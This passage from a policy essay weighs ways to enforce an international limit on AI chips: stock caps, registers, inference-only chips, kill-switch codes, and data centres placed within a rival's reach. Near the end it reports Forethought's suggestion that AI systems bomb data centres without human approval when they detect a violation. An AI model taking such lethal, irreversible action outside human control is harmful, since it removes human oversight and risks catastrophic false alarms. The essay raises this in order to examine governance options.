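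Forethought would instead ban new chips and chip factories at first, and let AI improve slowly through better algorithms. If governments later decided that more chips were safe, they could lift the ban. It would be far harder to persuade people to destroy data centres that their economies had come to depend on.

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that this was a very reasonable alternative, but he preferred Plan A's approach because governments can destroy chips but can't uninvent an algorithm. He also suspects that new kinds of AI are more likely to break existing safety methods than larger models of a familiar kind, or more copies of them. Safe AI may also be inefficient. If a model that reasons in readable English needs ten times as much computation as one that doesn't, a world with plenty of chips can still run the safer model.

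Tracking might also fail, and then nobody could enforce a limit on stocks. If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, mentions a ban on making any new AI chips as a fallback for a draft treaty. Inspectors would then have no new chips to track, but the world would give up everything those chips could have done.

### Chips that can only run models

A treaty could make chips unsuitable for training instead of limiting their number. The simplest way is to restrict the connections between small groups of chips, as Scher and Thiergart suggest for verification. This works well while inspectors are present, but after a breakout the owner can restore the fast connections. That would take time, though less if the owner had the equipment in storage, so inspectors would need to track network equipment too.

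A chip that was physically bad at training would be a more lasting solution. Scher and Thiergart include "inference-only chips", which can run models but not train them, among the technologies that developers need to start on early. But the millions of ordinary chips already sold could still be used for training. The danger from those chips depends on their number rather than their share of the world total, as Scher and colleagues argue about unmonitored chips. Twenty million old H100-equivalents could support the same breakout even if they made up only 1% of the world's computing power.

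Inference-only chips could also help with a breakout. Much of reinforcement learning consists of generating answers, which these chips would do well, and AI systems running on them could write code and design experiments for the forbidden run. Scher and Thiergart suggest building AI systems that refuse to help anyone violate international agreements. They think this is probably feasible for 2024 models after a few years of work, but may be extremely difficult for more capable ones. A government that had a model's weights could also try to train the refusal out of it.

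### Data centres within a rival's reach

Plan A relies on two ways of destroying chips, and Kokotajlo would use both. New American chips would stop working unless they regularly received a code from China, and Chinese chips would need codes from the United States. The new data centres would also be abroad, for example American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. If the deal collapsed, China could seize the sites in Mongolia and the United States could seize those in Canada. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the staff would presumably wreck the chips first to keep the enemy from getting them.

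The two methods have different weaknesses. Engineers might find a way round the codes, but not round the data centres' location in Mongolia. A host country, though, might refuse the data centres or use them to extract concessions, and Kokotajlo accepts that the negotiations could fail over who gets the power to destroy what.

Forethought raises the possibility that a state could fly troops into the country hosting its data centres to defend them, and suggests keeping that state's forces away from the host country. If Europe became a third AI power, some of its data centres might be within reach of the United States and others within reach of China. The United States would then depend on China to destroy some of them, and China might side with Europe.

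Joint guards would avoid some of this trouble. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the operator of a monitored facility can cut the power to all its chips from one point. Each facility can therefore be shut down quickly while its operator cooperates. But in a breakout by the host government, its soldiers would probably reach the switches before any foreign inspector did.

### Whether a rival would destroy the chips

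Forethought's main doubt is whether a government would destroy the other side's data centres if the deal were broken. The fear of retaliation that discourages a first strike in nuclear deterrence could, in Plan A, protect the state that broke the deal. If the United States started a forbidden project, China might hold back from destroying American data centres because it would expect to lose its own. The two countries would also have to destroy each other's chip factories and robot-run industry, or the defector could rebuild very quickly. By then, these industries might make up most of the physical economy.

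China would have another reason to hesitate. By Forethought's reading of Plan A, the United States would have 35% of the world's computing power in 2040 and China 20%. Each side could destroy only the chips added since the deal. Older chips, kept in storage, would survive, and about 80% of them would be American and 8% Chinese. As a race began, China would go from having more than half as much computing power as the United States to having a tenth as much.

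Kokotajlo agrees that the threat might fail. In the example he gave 80,000 Hours, a new American president favours faster AI, researchers have made real progress on safety, and US companies say they can now build superintelligence safely. Other governments aren't convinced but think things will probably be fine, so they don't wreck their economies to stop it. He says these governments would have had several years to study the risks, and would have acted if they had been frightened enough. That would be better than a race starting now. But governments could also hold back because shareholders and voters stood to lose a lot of money, however great the danger was.

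As a possible fix, Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval if they detect a violation. This would make the threat much more believable, but a false alarm would do much more harm.

Even if everything worked, Plan A would only return the world to the number of chips it had before the deal. The stock at the end of 2025 was already enough for a breakout within days. Kill switches on new chips therefore have the same effect as a freeze, while letting people use the chips in the meantime, but only if someone is willing to trigger the switches.

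### The case against stock caps

The most obvious drawback of a cap is losing the work the chips would have done. Epoch AI expected spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, equal to about 3% of the American economy. Many of those chips serve businesses, scientists and advertisers who will never train a frontier model. A training threshold would not restrict these users, whereas a strict stock cap would take away most of their computing power.

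Governments would also have to agree on each country's share of chips. A freeze at the levels Plan A assumes would leave the United States with ten times as many chips as China, and China would be unlikely to accept that for decades. Equal caps would require enormous American cuts. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 gave Britain, the United States and Japan battleship fleets in the ratio 5:5:3. Many Japanese officers resented it, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave. Some also oppose letting China catch up. Forethought worries that Plan A would put China in a much stronger position to win a race if the deal broke down.

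Finally, a low cap makes hidden chips much more valuable. If a government hid 100,000 of the million or so chips that Koopmanschap and Barten think might remain unaccounted for, its hidden stock would equal 0.5% of a world supply of 20 million legal chips. Kokotajlo argues that a secret project this small would struggle to overtake the open ones, and that if it could reach superintelligence in two years, the open projects could do so in a few months. But if every state were limited to 7,900 chips, the secret cluster would be more than twelve times as large as any state's legal stock.

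A cap also gives owners a reason to hide chips. A company that declares its chips under a register alone faces some paperwork and perhaps an inspection, but under a strict cap it would lose any chips it declared above the limit. Governments would therefore have to search harder for undeclared chips.

### What a register can still do

A register can't prevent a breakout, but it can provide a warning before one begins. If governments know how many chips a rival has and where they are, they can calculate its breakout time and prepare a response that would work within that time. They can also watch for changes that shorten it, such as the rival buying far more chips than its customers need or moving half a million of them to one campus, and ask why before any training starts.

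Without a reliable count, Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to suspect each other of hiding chips, which could undermine the whole agreement. The register also shows inspectors where to install monitoring equipment and shutdown controls, the only measures fast enough to help if the stock of chips is very large.

A later cap would need the same information. Negotiators can't freeze or divide up a stock they haven't counted, and a few years of accurate declarations would help both sides judge whether they could trust a limit. But the stock keeps growing while they wait. If it kept tripling every year, a freeze two years after the register would start with nine times as many chips, and breakout would take one-ninth as long if algorithms hadn't changed.
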